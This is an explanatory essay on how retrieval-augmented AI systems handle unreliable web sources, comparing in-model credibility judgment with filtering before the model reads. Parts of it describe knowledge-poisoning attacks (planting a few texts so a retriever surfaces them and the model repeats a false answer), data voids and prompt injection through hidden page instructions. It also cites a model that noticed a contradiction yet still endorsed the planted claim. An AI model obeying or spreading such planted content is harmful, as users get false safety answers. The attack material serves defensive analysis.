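# Unreliable sources in AI answers: judging them in the model or filtering them out beforehand

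## How an unreliable source reaches an answer

Many AI systems search before they answer. When someone types a question into ChatGPT's search feature or Google's AI Overviews, software finds a handful of pages, and a large language model (a program trained on vast amounts of text to generate new text) writes an answer from them. Engineers call this retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG. The name comes from *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks* (Lewis, Perez and colleagues, 2020), which joined a search component to a text-generating model so that the model's owners could update its knowledge by swapping the documents it searched.

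RAG helps with facts too recent or too specialized for the model to have learned in training. It also makes the answer depend on the search results, some of which will be wrong, out of date, or written by someone with a stake in the answer. Developers have two broad remedies. In model-side judgment, the model that writes the answer determines how much to rely on each document it reads. In pipeline-side filtering, other components remove, demote or check documents before that model reads them. A developer can use both, and the debate is mostly about which to rely on more.

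### From publication to answer

In an invented case, a user asks whether the manufacturer has recalled her electric heater. A safety regulator has published a notice of the recall, but writers on three shopping blogs say there is no recall.

The operator of an AI system has almost no control at the publication stage. The main checks are editors, forum moderators and Wikipedia's volunteers, who stop some bad pages. A careful publisher can also attach provenance, a record of who published a document and whether anyone has altered it since, which can be checked at later stages.

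Indexing comes next. A crawler fetches the pages, software reduces them to plain text and cuts the text into chunks, and the system stores each chunk in searchable form. Lewis and colleagues cut one copy of Wikipedia into 21 million chunks of 100 words. An operator can exclude a page at this stage. According to Google's guide for website owners, a page must be in the ordinary Search index to appear in Google's AI features, which also depend on its spam-blocking systems. But pages can be missing for reasons unrelated to quality. OpenAI excludes sites that opt out of its search crawler from ChatGPT's search answers, though they can still appear as navigational links. A regulator's site could therefore be left out because a cautious webmaster opted out, while blogs remain. ChatGPT may also visit a page live in response to a user's question, so an operator who checks pages only at indexing can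 still let in unreliable ones.

*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) recommends storing timestamps and authorship with each chunk of text. If a developer discards them during indexing, every later component has to infer who wrote a passage and when.

Retrieval starts when the question arrives. The retriever, the component that finds candidate documents, commonly turns the question and every chunk into embeddings: long lists of numbers, arranged so that texts with similar meanings get similar numbers. It then computes sim(q, d), the closeness of question q to document d, and keeps the k documents with the highest values. Lewis and colleagues trained their system with k at 5 and at 10. Nothing in sim(q, d) refers to truth or to the publisher, a weakness that Hwang, Park and colleagues (2024), in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Estimation of Source Reliability*, identify in the standard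 design. For the heater, suppose the scores come out like this:

| Document | Claim | Similarity to the question |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Shopping blog A | No recall | 0.90 |
| Shopping blog B | No recall | 0.88 |
| Shopping blog C | No recall | 0.86 |
| Regulator's notice | Recall | 0.80 |

This could easily happen if the bloggers write the way shoppers ask and the regulator writes in model numbers and hazard classes. A system that passes on only the top three results would then leave out the notice. The model would get three sources that all agree, and however well it judged them, it would lack the one document it needs. A second search might find the notice, or it might return a fourth blog. Google describes a "query fan-out", in which the model generates several related queries alongside the user's own, and a query worded for recall notices could bring the regulator to the top.

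Many systems add a reranker, usually a slower model that processes the question and each candidate together and reorders the candidates before the top few go on. An ordinary reranker still measures relevance, and "there is no recall on this heater" is highly relevant because it answers the question directly. A developer can also rank by other factors, such as the page's age or the type of publisher, and can remove any source not on an allowlist, a list of the only sources the system may use.

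The answering model first reads the remaining passages when software places them in its input beside the question. It can then discount a passage (give it less weight) or discard it. It can also compare passages with one another and with what it learned in training. When it writes, it can report a disagreement, or it can abstain, which means declining to answer because the evidence is insufficient or in conflict. It can also cite its sources so that the user can make the last check by opening them. In the heater case, the user clicks and finds a blog that confirms the answer.

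Researchers have tried defenses at several of these points. *DenialRAG* (2026), a study of attacks on RAG, tests five: rewriting the question before the search, instructing the model to be skeptical, removing passages that conflict with the other evidence or with the model's own knowledge, taking a vote among answers drawn from separate groups of passages, and having the model reconcile the passages with what it already knows. All five act after the false document has entered the collection.

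### Kinds of bad evidence

The three bloggers could be wrong for different reasons. One may have misread a model number, which is an honest error. Another may have written in March about a heater that the manufacturer recalled in October, so the post was true when it was written but is now outdated. The third blog may be filler, one of a thousand pages that somebody generated, without checking any facts, to catch searches for "is X recalled". Or the seller may have paid a blogger to plant a falsehood. A trade association's page would be partisan content, perhaps accurate sentence by sentence but with the burn injuries left out.

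Outdated, disputed and false pages call for different treatment, and *DRAGged into CONFLICTS* (Cattan, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025) presents a dataset built around that idea. The team, mostly at Google Research, took 458 questions with an average of 9.2 search results each and had expert annotators record whether the results conflicted and why. A search for how many countries recognize same-sex marriage returned pages giving 35, 37 and 38, depending on when they were written, and a model should prefer the newest. On a contested question, such as whether fasting helps people with diabetes, it should set out the dispute neutrally, and a filter that deleted one side would introduce an error. A model should ignore a false page. The paper's example of "misinformation" looks like an innocent mistake, since the page gives May 30, 2017 as the release date of a television season when that was the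 date of its last episode.

The annotators found 62 questions with a conflict due to outdated information and only 5 with misinformation. The team chose questions likely to produce conflicts and warns that the mix may not match the mix in ordinary searches. It suggests that misinformation was rare because search engines already demote or block poor pages before they reach the top ten. Testing a model's judgment on ordinary search results therefore measures how it handles the pages that remain after much of the filtering has been done. Researchers who want to test models on more falsehoods mostly have to create them.

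Filler does harm partly by displacing other sources. Google's spam policy against "scaled content abuse" covers making separate pages for every possible variation of a search, mainly to manipulate rankings or AI answers. Such pages may contain no false statements, but if they fill the three places that the system passes on, the regulator's notice is still left out.

Planted falsehoods are the rarest of these in Cattan and colleagues' data, if they appear there at all, but a large share of the security research is about them. Knowledge poisoning means planting false documents where a system will retrieve them, in order to change its answers. Zou, Geng and colleagues (2024) gave an early demonstration in *PoisonedRAG*. For each question they attacked, they picked a wrong answer and wrote a few texts to support it. Each text had to resemble the question closely enough for the retriever to select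 it, and had to lead a model that read it to give the wrong answer. Their main measure, the attack success rate, is the share of targeted questions on which the system gives the attacker's answer. They reached 97% on a standard set of questions by planting five texts per question in a collection of 2,681,468 genuine ones, without access to the retriever or the model.

Five planted texts among 2.7 million can be enough because the model receives only the few top-ranked passages, and five can be a majority of those. According to *Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025), the method works only when the planted texts outnumber the correct ones among those retrieved. That is difficult on a well-covered subject but poses little difficulty in a data void, a question on which so little has been published that one page can supply the whole answer. Nie, Li and colleagues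 (2026), in *When Poison Fails After Retrieval*, found that many older attacks become much less effective when a longer pipeline splits documents into chunks and reranks them. The 97% figure is therefore best treated as a historical result, since developers have replaced the models and pipelines it came from. It did establish that an attacker needs very few texts if they are among the passages retrieved.

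An attacker can also plant a page with hidden instructions telling the model to give a certain answer whenever a certain question comes up. Security researchers call this prompt injection, and Zou and colleagues distinguish it from their own method. It requires different remedies, because a developer can try to build a system that follows no instructions from documents, but a useful system must still take facts from them. The dispute over whether to judge credibility in the model or filter sources beforehand is about pages that state falsehoods.

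### Scoring, applying and enforcing

Dealing with an unreliable source involves three jobs, and either the model or the filter can do any of them. The first is to produce a credibility score, a grade or number for how far to believe a source or document. The second is to use that score to change something, such as the order of a ranking or the weight of a passage in the answer. The third is to enforce the result, so that a document that fails the test does not shape the answer anyway. People who argue over whether the model or the filter should deal with bad pages tend to treat these three jobs as one.

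Scoring is the easiest step to move into or out of the model. In *Source-Aware Reranking for Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, Koganti and Garrido-Lestache Belinchon (2026) score sources outside the model with a table they wrote by hand, which gives government sources 0.90 and blogs 0.50. Hwang and colleagues estimate each source's reliability by checking its answers against those of other sources. Cattan and colleagues prompted the answering model itself to reason about why its sources disagreed, and its answers improved.

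Khatri, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Do We Need an LLM to Know Why Sources Conflict?*, then used the same dataset to compare general language models with 11 "decision models" at labeling each conflict. Decision models return probabilities over fixed options and write no text. They chose the right label for 50.0% to 67.0% of 406 test questions, compared with 61.3% for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 70.0% for the newer Gemini 3.8 Flash. Answering "no conflict" every time would have scored 35%. When another model wrote answers from these labels, labels from 10 of the 11 decision models led to appropriate behavior as often as the language model's did. Neither kind of model was much good at spotting misinformation, but the test set had only four such questions, so one more correct label could change that result a lot.

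The score can also be applied on either side. Koganti and Garrido-Lestache Belinchon multiply similarity by the score for the source type. With their numbers, the regulator's notice gets 0.80 × 0.90 = 0.72, the blogs get 0.45, 0.44 and 0.43, and the notice moves from last place to first. Their system collects three times as many candidates as it will pass on and reweights them all before choosing which to pass on. If it had reweighted only the top three, the notice would have been left out because all three blogs initially ranked above it.

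In *Not All Contexts Are Equal*, Pan, Cao and colleagues (2024) let the model weigh the sources. They compute a label of high, medium or low credibility separately and put it beside each document in the model's input. Existing models, including the ChatGPT of the time, made little use of the labels, so the team trained models to use them. Current models may or may not still need that training, but the case shows that a system can have credibility scores and make little use of them.

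Enforcement gets the least attention of the three. A pipeline deletes the page, so the page cannot influence the answer. A model has to ignore what it has just read, and that can fail. *Cordon-MAS* (Yu, Xing and colleagues, 2026) reports cases in which a model noted a contradiction in its reasoning and still endorsed the planted claim. In the paper's own system, an extractor reads the raw documents and reduces them to short factual claims, an auditor compares the claims across sources, and a gate determines whether enough reliable evidence remains to answer. The component that writes the answer receives only the claims that got through.

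Yu and colleagues ran all this on an ordinary chat model, DeepSeek-Chat, so describing the choice as AI judgment against mechanical rules can mislead. A fact-verification module, a separate component that tests a document's claims against other evidence, may itself be a language model, with a language model's blind spots. It still counts as pipeline-side filtering if it acts before the answering model reads the document. Pan and colleagues' arrangement combines both approaches, since the pipeline scores the documents and the model weighs them.

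### Four questions for comparing the approaches

Suppose the heater system passes ten documents to the model, including the notice. The model may discount the blogs if it rates them as unreliable, or it may detect the conflict and still give the majority answer. If it reliably discounts them, much of the case for filtering documents out beforehand weakens.

Another question is which approach works better for topics and sources its designers never considered. A score based on categories such as "government" or "blog" is easy to assign to a regulator or a shopping site, but harder to assign to a consumer group that launched last week.

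It matters which approach an outsider can audit, because a regulator who learns that an AI system has been telling people an unsafe heater is safe will want to know why and get it fixed. With filtering, an engineer can look up a source's score of 0.50 in a table and change it. A model's reasons for believing a blog are harder to find, though a long chain of filters can also be hard to follow.

The last question is which defense fails less badly under attack. Koganti and Garrido-Lestache Belinchon concede that someone who knew their scheme could put a high-reliability label on a misleading page and escape the penalty entirely. Someone who knows that the model does the judging can write a page to persuade it. Both defenses will sometimes fail, and what the user gets when they do (a refusal, a hedged answer, or a confident assurance that her heater is fine) matters as much as how often they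 fail.

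## The case for letting the model judge its sources

People who favor letting the model judge sources can argue that a page may be excellent evidence for one claim and poor evidence for another, so no single grade for the page or its publisher will be right for every question. If the manufacturer of a recalled heater posts a page saying its heaters are safe, that page is conclusive evidence of what the manufacturer says but much weaker evidence that the heaters are safe. The regulator is the best source on the recall, but a shopping blogger who has tested a dozen heaters is probably a better source on which one is quietest.

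*Resolving Conflicting Evidence in Automated Fact-Checking* (Ge, Wu and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a Mehr News Agency report that the footballer Paul Pogba had quit the French national team over President Macron's comments on Islamist terrorism. The BBC reported that Pogba called such stories "total fake" and planned to take legal action. Media Bias/Fact Check, which grades news publishers for factual reliability and political bias, flags Mehr as untrustworthy, so a filter built on its grades would drop the Mehr page. That does no harm if the user wants to know whether Pogba quit, but the page is one of the best documents available if she wants to know which outlets spread the rumor.

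The BBC page is also credible partly because it includes a denial from Pogba himself, who would know. That denial would be good evidence even in a less reputable paper. A developer could try to capture this with separate scores for different kinds of question, but would have to think of those kinds in advance.

### What a model can take into account

A model that has all four heater pages in its input can compare them. Suppose blog A gives a model number one letter different from the one in the regulator's notice, blog B dates from March, seven months before the recall, and blog C repeats two of A's sentences word for word. Each detail is a reason to give that blog less weight, and the model can combine these details with what it learned in training about recalls, for instance that they often cover only some production runs. A pipeline would need separate components to compare model numbers,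 compare dates and detect copying, and a developer would have to decide how to combine the results. Cattan and colleagues found that answers improve when a model first reasons about why its sources disagree, which modestly supports the idea that models can do some of this.

Letting the model judge sources also requires no list of good and bad sites. Such lists are always incomplete: Ge and colleagues had to mark a source's background as missing whenever Media Bias/Fact Check had not rated it. A model can at least read a page from a consumer group that launched last week and check whether it names the heater, cites a notice and gives a date. But this saves less upkeep than it seems to, because some of a model's information about publishers comes from its training data and also goes out of date, for example when a new owner buys a respected site and fills it with advertising. Someone still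 has to update the model or give it newer information, though that person is no longer the operator.

Judgment may also improve as models do, whereas a table that gives every blog a score of 0.50 will keep doing so until someone edits it. The evidence so far is mixed. In Khatri and colleagues' comparison, the newer Gemini model labeled conflicts more accurately than the older one. But Ge and colleagues found no clear advantage for GPT-4o, then one of OpenAI's leading models, over the open models in their main experiment. Better judgment also helps only if it affects the answer, and a model's doubts about a source sometimes don't.

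### Discounting and discarding in numbers

Is the user better off if the model receives all four pages and gives the three blogs little weight, or if a filter removes the blogs first?

We can work this out with Bayes' rule. The odds of a recall are the probability that there is one divided by the probability that there isn't. Each independent piece of evidence multiplies those odds by how likely the evidence would be if there were a recall, divided by how likely it would be if there weren't. We assume that the odds start even and that, whether or not there is a recall, the notice is right 90% of the time and each blog is right 60% of the time. The notice then multiplies the odds by 0.9/0.1, or 9. Each blog's denial multiplies them by 0.4/0.6, which is the same as dividing by 1.5.

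| Treatment of the blogs | Odds for a recall | Probability | Assumption |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Count all three | 9 / 1.5³ = 2.67 | 73% | The bloggers made their errors independently |
| Count one | 9 / 1.5 = 6 | 86% | All three blogs carry one copied text |
| Drop all three | 9 | 90% | The blogs carry no information |

All three treatments favor a recall, and dropping the blogs gives the most confidence in it, at 90%. If the bloggers really did check independently, that figure is too high, because only about 73 of every 100 cases with this pattern of evidence would be real recalls. A system that discards the blogs would also report 90% if all three had confirmed the recall, when the correct figure would be 97%. The filter is right on average, because the notice is right 90% of the time across every pattern the blogs could show, but it reports the same figure for doubtful cases as for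 safe ones.

With these numbers, the three blogs never overturn the notice, so keeping them makes the stated confidence more accurate but doesn't change the verdict. At 73%, a careful model has a reason to search again or ask the user for the heater's model number. The benefit is limited, though, because she should unplug a heater that might catch fire whether the confidence is 73% or 90%.

Weak sources matter more when the strong one is missing. If no notice confirms or denies a recall, three independent blogs that deny it raise the chance of no recall from 50% to 77%. A filter that dropped the blogs would leave the system at 50%. A 77% chance of being right is enough to make an answer about a shop's Sunday hours useful, but it would be better to abstain on a fire hazard, because there is a 23% chance that the reassurance is false.

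The case for keeping the blogs depends heavily on whether the model can tell independent denials from copies. Six independent denials would lower the odds of a recall to 9/1.5⁶, or 0.79, and the system would favor "no recall" with 56% probability, but six copies of one denial should count as one and leave the odds at 6 to 1 in favor of a recall. A model that mistakes copies for independent denials would therefore let anyone with six websites override the regulator, and the user would then be better off with the filter.

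A blog can also carry no information, in which case dropping it is right. If a filler site publishes a "no recall" page for every product, the page would exist whether or not there was a recall, so finding it doesn't change the odds of one. A denial that the seller paid for could even be evidence of a recall. Suppose sellers buy such posts for 30% of recalled products but only 10% of products with no recall. Finding one would then triple the odds of a recall. To reason this way, a model would have to recognize that the post was paid for, which is hard, but it can't even try if a filter has already deleted the page.

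Two of the assumptions are unrealistic. Most heaters are not under recall, so starting from even odds is too generous. If one heater in fifty is under recall, the same four pages leave only a 5% chance of a recall, which is absurdly low given that one of them is an official notice. The 90% figure causes this error. Regulators may be slow to publish a notice, but they very rarely publish one for a recall that doesn't exist. Suppose a notice appears for 90% of recalled heaters and for one in a thousand heaters that haven't been recalled. Finding a notice then multiplies the odds of a recall by 900, and the probability rises to 84% even after counting the three independent denials against it. So a notice is very strong evidence of a recall, while the lack of one is much weaker evidence against it. A single reliability score for "government site" can't express that difference, but a model that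 knows how recalls work might.

### What developers ask of their models

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, asks for roughly this kind of judgment in *Claude’s Constitution*, a description of the values and behavior it wants from Claude, which it also uses in training. As of June 2026, the document treats search results, shared documents and the outputs of software tools as "conversational inputs" and says Claude should use good judgment about all of them. Claude may reasonably trust a well-established programming tool unless there is clear evidence of a fault, but should show "appropriate skepticism toward content from low-quality or unreliable websites". The passage doesn't list such websites or explain how to identify them.

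Anthropic's general reasons for preferring judgment resemble the argument about credibility scores. It says rules are predictable and make violations easier to identify, but "often fail to anticipate every situation". It thinks rules make more sense when errors would have very serious consequences, when individual judgment may not be robust enough, or when the lack of a firm commitment would give people an incentive to manipulate the model. Anthropic was writing about Claude's conduct as a whole, not about web pages, but these exceptions fit the heater example fairly well, since a wrong answer could cause a house fire and the seller has a strong incentive to manipulate the model.

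OpenAI's equivalent document, the *Model Spec* (version of October 27, 2025), deals mainly with whose instructions a model should follow. It sets out a "chain of command" with OpenAI's own rules at the top, then developers, then users. Tool outputs and quoted text have no authority, so the model should ignore any instructions in them unless someone higher in the chain has delegated authority to them. That protects against prompt injection but leaves open how far the model should believe a page that merely states, falsely, that there is no recall. The *Model Spec* also lists incorrect medication dosages as an example of a factual mistake. It recommends expressing uncertainty and giving users the information they need to decide for themselves, which would help with a false page if the model doubted it.

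OpenAI reorganized its Model Spec on October 29, 2026. According to Infobae's *ChatGPT ahora tiene su propio manual de ética y valores* (2026), it is now based on five values, including honesty and transparency, and has new guidance on how to use context. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, the blogger thezvi compared it with an earlier version and found the chain of command "fundamentally unchanged". However, OpenAI now lists manipulation by third parties as a separate risk, whereas in 2025 malicious instructions on a website were only an example under another heading. thezvi also thinks OpenAI and Anthropic have moved further apart, with OpenAI relying on principles and rules of action while Anthropic emphasizes character.

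Anthropic warns that Claude's behavior might not always reflect the constitution, and CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines* reports that OpenAI makes the same admission about its current models. The documents are therefore evidence of what the developers want, but experiments are needed to show whether a model can tell an unreliable website from a reliable one.

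### Comparing experts' ratings with a model's

An experiment by Ge and colleagues bears on this indirectly. They turned claims that professional fact-checkers had already settled into yes-or-no questions and collected the top ten Google results for each in September 2024. The main test set was the 611 questions for which GPT-4 found pages on both sides. Three open models (Llama 3.1, Qwen-2 and Mistral) answered each question from the five most relevant paragraphs.

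The team tried two sources of information about publishers. One was the expert ratings from Media Bias/Fact Check alone. The other filled the gaps in those ratings with a language model, which searched Google for the publisher's background, its past ratings and any history of misinformation, and wrote a summary. The researchers used each version in several ways. They deleted pages from low-rated publishers before the model read anything, or they left the pages in and put a description of the publisher beside each paragraph. Accuracy on the 611 questions, in percent, came out like this when the models answered directly:

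| Treatment | Llama 3.1 | Qwen-2 | Mistral |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No information about publishers | 71.4 | 78.4 | 77.6 |
| Deletion, expert ratings only | 71.5 | 78.4 | 77.7 |
| Deletion, gaps filled by a model | 67.1 | 78.1 | 75.5 |
| Description, expert ratings only | 73.2 | 79.2 | 79.9 |
| Description, gaps filled by a model | 75.0 | 79.1 | 80.0 |

Every model did better with descriptions of its sources than with unreliable sources deleted, as the argument for discounting predicts. Ge and colleagues suggest that deletion can remove the contrasting evidence a model needs to recognize a falsehood, and that reducing a detailed description to a single grade loses information. They also added a credibility score to each paragraph's relevance score in the ranking. This lowered accuracy for all three models, probably because the most credible publisher often doesn't have the most relevant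 page.

When the system deleted pages based on their ratings, using a model to fill gaps in the expert ratings reduced accuracy, by more than four points for Llama 3.1. When the answering model instead read the same kind of material as a description, the additions did little harm and sometimes helped. A plausible explanation is that a mistaken deletion is final, whereas the answering model can override a mistaken description if the paragraph beside it looks sound. However, when the researchers had the models reason step by step before answering, two of the three did worse with the model-written additions than with expert ratings alone.

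None of these gains is large. Answering "no" to all 611 questions would have scored 79.5%, because most of the claims were false, and of the results above, only Mistral with descriptions beat that. The models do better than this strategy on macro-F1, which gives equal weight to the "yes" and "no" questions, but even on that score the descriptions raised Llama 3.1 and Mistral by only two to three points over no information. These are also older models, from about the same generation as those Pan and colleagues had to train to use credibility labels.

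The experiment is also a poor test of unaided judgment, since the models that did best had help from experts. In the test closest to unaided, models had no information about publishers and were told to set aside misleading passages before answering. This instruction raised accuracy by less than a point for Llama 3.1 and Qwen-2 and lowered it by 1.5 points for Mistral.

People did not set a high standard either. The human annotators who checked the dataset rated 95.8% of mainstream news sources as credible or neutral, but they also trusted 69.8% of the misleading sources that Media Bias/Fact Check had flagged as unreliable. In a much smaller test, four language-technology researchers answered questions about 20 of the claims and got about half right, with or without background on the publishers. A model would therefore not need to be very accurate to match an ordinary reader's sense of which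 sites are reliable.

### Borrowed reputations and missing pages

Even if a model's ratings closely matched the experts', a skeptic could say that the model had only absorbed the publishers' reputations from its training text, which is full of people praising the BBC and complaining about tabloids. The objection applies even more directly to the model-written summaries in Ge and colleagues' experiment, because the model had searched for past ratings and could repeat whatever it found.

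Reputation is still useful evidence. Most people who trust a regulator's notice have never checked one, and they are usually right to trust it. But a model that judges sources by reputation is in effect using a list of approved sources, hidden in its training where no one can easily read or correct it. Like such a list, it will misjudge new sites and bad pages from good publishers. It could also pick up any political slant in what people write about news outlets. OpenAI's updated Model Spec addresses a related problem. In an example that thezvi quotes, a user who has called herself a committed Democrat asks about a Supreme Court decision, and the model should still report what both supporters and critics say. That guards against slanting an answer to please the user, but a slant in which newspapers the model considers reliable would need a separate test.

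An experimenter could test whether a model judges an article's content or relies on its publisher's reputation by showing the model the same article under two publishers' names, then a careful article and a careless one under the same name. If only the name changes the model's answer, the model loses most of its advantage over a list that filters sources beforehand. The case for letting the model judge depends on it responding to what is on the page, such as the wrong model number or the March date. Agreement with experts about whole websites can't show that it does.

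The other objection is that a model can't weigh a page it never receives. If the search passes on only the top three results, for example, the model may not receive the recall notice. Anthropic tells Claude's users that the quality of its responses depends on its sources, and advises them to open the pages it cites. That helps users catch a page the model has misread, but a page it never received won't be among the citations.

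Defenders of model judgment can reply that good judgment includes noticing what is missing. A person who knew about recalls would expect to find a regulator's page and would search again if they found only three shopping blogs. A model that can run its own searches could do the same. This is probably the best reply available, but it works only if the model questions the evidence even when its sources all agree, and if the recall notice is in the search index.

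The developer could instead give the model more to read from the start. Ge and colleagues tested this on the 287 questions where human annotators had confirmed the conflict, doubling the input from five paragraphs to ten, with expert descriptions attached. The accuracy of direct answers barely changed, going from 72.8% to 71.8% for Llama 3.1 and from 78.4% to 79.1% for Qwen-2. But when the researchers also told Qwen-2 to set aside unreliable sources, doubling the input lowered its accuracy from 80.5% to 65.2%. Newer models may cope better with long inputs, but a developer who widens the search enough to include the regulator's notice will usually bring in more blogs too.

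## The case for filtering by source before the model reads

A page that the search never passes to the model can't sway the answer, unless the model already absorbed it in training. If the heater system removes the three shopping blogs first, it doesn't matter how persuasive they are or how many there are. The model also no longer has to work out which denials are copies of one another, which was the weakest point in the case for keeping the blogs. Yu and colleagues found that a model can notice a contradiction and still endorse the planted claim, but this matters only for pages that reach the model.

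A rule that excludes a blog excludes it for every user and every question, so a tester who checks the rule once knows how it will apply to all later answers. A model's assessment of the same blog can change with the wording of the question, the order of the pages and the randomness in how it generates text. Looking up a site in a table also takes almost no computation, whereas a model has to process each doubtful page to assess it.

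Errors are also easier to trace with a source filter, because a person wrote its rules. If a system repeats a false claim from a fake recall site on its approved list, an investigator can ask who added the site, when and why. When a model judges sources itself, the people who trained it can rarely identify the decision that led it to rely on a particular page.

Supporters of filtering can admit that lists are crude. They only need to claim that on some questions a few publishers are so much better than the rest that it is worth excluding the rest. For example, with the more realistic figures in the earlier recall calculation, a notice multiplied the odds of a recall by 900, while an independent blog's denial divided them by 1.5. A filter that keeps the notice and drops the blogs loses very little evidence.

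### Allowlists and blocklists in current search tools

An allowlist admits only approved sites, while a blocklist admits every site that isn't on it. A new site therefore gets past a blocklist but not an allowlist, whether it belongs to the heater's seller or to a consumer group that launched last week. A blocklist suits an operator who mostly trusts the search engine and wants to remove a few known offenders, and an allowlist suits one who can name nearly all the good sources in advance.

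OpenAI and Anthropic let developers who build products on their models either limit web searches to listed domains or block listed domains. According to OpenAI's developer guide *Web search*, a request can include up to 100 allowed domains or up to 100 blocked ones. Each entry also covers the site's subdomains, so an entry for regulator.example would cover a recalls section at recalls.regulator.example. A hundred entries are plenty for a drug-information service, but too few to allow one product-safety regulator per country or to keep blocking the sites of someone who registers new ones in bulk.

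Two sample requests in the guide, both about the drug semaglutide, happen to illustrate the two approaches. In one, the developer asks the model to "prioritize reliable, up-to-date sources" such as peer-reviewed research and health organizations, but lets it search the whole web. In the other, the developer allows only PubMed, ClinicalTrials.gov, the World Health Organization and two US agencies, the CDC and the FDA. The second request also blocks Reddit, Quora and Wikipedia, which looks redundant because none of them is on the allowlist.

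Anthropic's filters work in much the same way, except that a request containing both kinds of list fails with an error, according to its *Web search tool* guide. Administrators can also restrict the domains for their whole organization. In a September 2025 version of the guide, Anthropic said that a request could narrow the organization's list but not widen it. This puts the argument about responsibility into practice. A hospital, for example, could make one person responsible for the list, and a programmer in another department couldn't add a supplement shop to it.

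All of this is optional. OpenAI's tool for building agents, for instance, applies no domain filter unless the developer supplies one. The name of Anthropic's "dynamic filtering" can also mislead. Claude writes and runs code that sorts through the search results before they enter its input, but the purpose is to keep relevant text and reduce processing, so a blog's denial of the recall would probably get through.

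Whether a filter gives the same result every time also depends on the software that enforces it. In a thread on OpenAI's forum titled *Web_search filters.blocked_domains appears to be ignored in some cases*, a developer reported that blocked domains appeared among the consulted sources 13 times in 213 test cases, and 5 or 65 times in other runs. Another participant couldn't reproduce the problem, and the developer didn't see it again in two or three later runs. It also wasn't clear whether the blocked pages had influenced any answers. This is weak evidence of a lasting fault, but developers can easily check for one. OpenAI lets them request the address of every page consulted, which is often a longer list than the citations, and a few lines of code can compare it with the blocklist.

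### Closed libraries in medicine

Some medical services go further and don't search the open web at all. UpToDate is a reference work that doctors have used for more than 30 years. Its AI version draws only on UpToDate's own articles and links every answer to them, according to the publisher's product page, Wolters Kluwer's *UpToDate Expert AI*. In Fierce Healthcare's *Wolters Kluwer jumps into the AI market*, executives make the same point, contrasting the product with web-connected tools like ChatGPT. This arrangement has an advantage over an ordinary allowlist because the operator is also the publisher, so its editors can correct a wrong article as well as withhold it.

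OpenEvidence, a question-answering service for doctors, uses a much larger library from many publishers. The trade publication Knowledgespeak describes its principle as "gold in, gold out" and reports that it has licensed more than 400 journals from the publisher Wiley, along with the Cochrane Database of Systematic Reviews. It also has agreements with *JAMA* and *The New England Journal of Medicine*. OpenEvidence's *Why Was This Source Cited?* describes three labels that appear beside references: high relevance, research from the past year and "Top Journal". The last label has the usual weakness of judging a paper by its source, since a small, poorly designed trial in a famous journal gets it while a large, careful one in a minor journal doesn't.

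It is hard to say how much the closed library itself contributes. *OpenEvidence Clinical Question-Answering Platform*, a systematic review of research up to January 2026, found eleven studies of the service and called the evidence heterogeneous. A researcher would have to run the same model on the same questions with and without the restriction to isolate the library's effect.

In OpenAI's medical products, a model chooses sources from a restricted pool. ChatGPT for Healthcare searches "thousands of medical sources", according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT connects health records and healthcare sources*. The system picks the sources for each question, and OpenAI's *ChatGPT for Healthcare* presents not having to set up filters as a convenience. OpenAI's *ChatGPT for Clinicians* describes the same arrangement in a version for individual US clinicians. A hospital that wants a narrower pool can add a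 plugin limited to nine official healthcare sources, or connect UpToDate Expert AI. The model must still evaluate the sources in any of these pools, because peer-reviewed studies contradict one another and guidelines go out of date.

### Ranking by source

Reranking by source is milder, since it moves weak pages down without forbidding them. As a formula, the multiplication in the earlier heater example is

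score(q, d) = sim(q, d) × λ(s)

where λ(s) is the reliability prior, a credibility score fixed in advance for source type s. Suppose a developer gives regulators a prior of 1.0 and blogs 0.6, instead of the earlier 0.90 and 0.50. The four heater pages then come out like this:

| Document | Similarity | Prior | Score | Old rank | New rank |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Regulator's notice | 0.80 | 1.0 | 0.80 | 4 | 1 |
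| Shopping blog A | 0.90 | 0.6 | 0.54 | 1 | 2 |
| Shopping blog B | 0.88 | 0.6 | 0.53 | 2 | 3 |
| Shopping blog C | 0.86 | 0.6 | 0.52 | 3 | 4 |

The result doesn't depend on the exact figure of 0.6. The notice ranks first whenever the blogs' prior is below about 0.89 (0.80/0.90), and in the top three whenever that prior is below about 0.93 (0.80/0.86). A developer who is unsure whether to set the blogs' prior at 0.5 or 0.7 gets the same order either way.

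But a system that passes on three pages now passes on the notice and two blogs, so the model still receives two denials and one recall. Reranking gets the notice to the model but doesn't determine how the model will interpret it. The developer could add a cutoff that drops everything scoring 0.60 or less. A blog can score at most 0.60, even with a perfect similarity of 1, so that cutoff would exclude every blog and turn the ranking into an allowlist.

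Koganti and Garrido-Lestache Belinchon tested the formula on 120 health documents, using ten questions about subjects such as vaccine safety and drug interactions. Precision at five, the share of the top five results that are relevant, rose from 0.48 to 0.72. The gain depended on the gap between the priors for trusted and distrusted sources. On the four questions they held back for testing, limiting the priors to a range of 0.25 raised precision only from 0.50 to 0.55. Their standard range of 0.65 raised it to 0.80, and a wider range did no better.

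These gains are weaker evidence about false information than they seem, because "relevant" meant only that a document was on the right topic, whoever published it and whether or not it was true. The experiment also tested only retrieval, so no model wrote any answers. The researchers had planted ten misleading documents, and reranking reduced their share of the top five only from 0.32 to 0.28. The share fell on four questions, stayed the same on four and rose on two, and at least one planted document was in the top five for every question. The researchers attribute the two increases to reranking also pushing down harmless documents from low-rated sources, which made room for planted ones. With only ten questions, they ran no test of statistical significance and call the results exploratory.

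Even this modest effect depended on metadata, the descriptive information stored with each document, that identified the weak sources. The planted pages were accurately labeled as written by users or AI systems. On the open web, somebody has to assign those labels, and mistakes have serious consequences. In the researchers' table, a source of unknown type gets a prior of 0.35, lower than a blog's 0.50, so an unclassified consumer group would rank below the bloggers it is trying to correct.

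Ge and colleagues measured the accuracy of answers, which is a better guide to what users would see, and it fell when they ranked partly by credibility. They added the scores, whereas Koganti and Garrido-Lestache Belinchon multiplied them, and the two studies used different data, so the results don't directly contradict each other. But better-looking search results don't guarantee better answers. Developers can also estimate the priors from data instead of writing them by hand, which may help if the handwritten priors are the problem.

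### Signatures and content credentials

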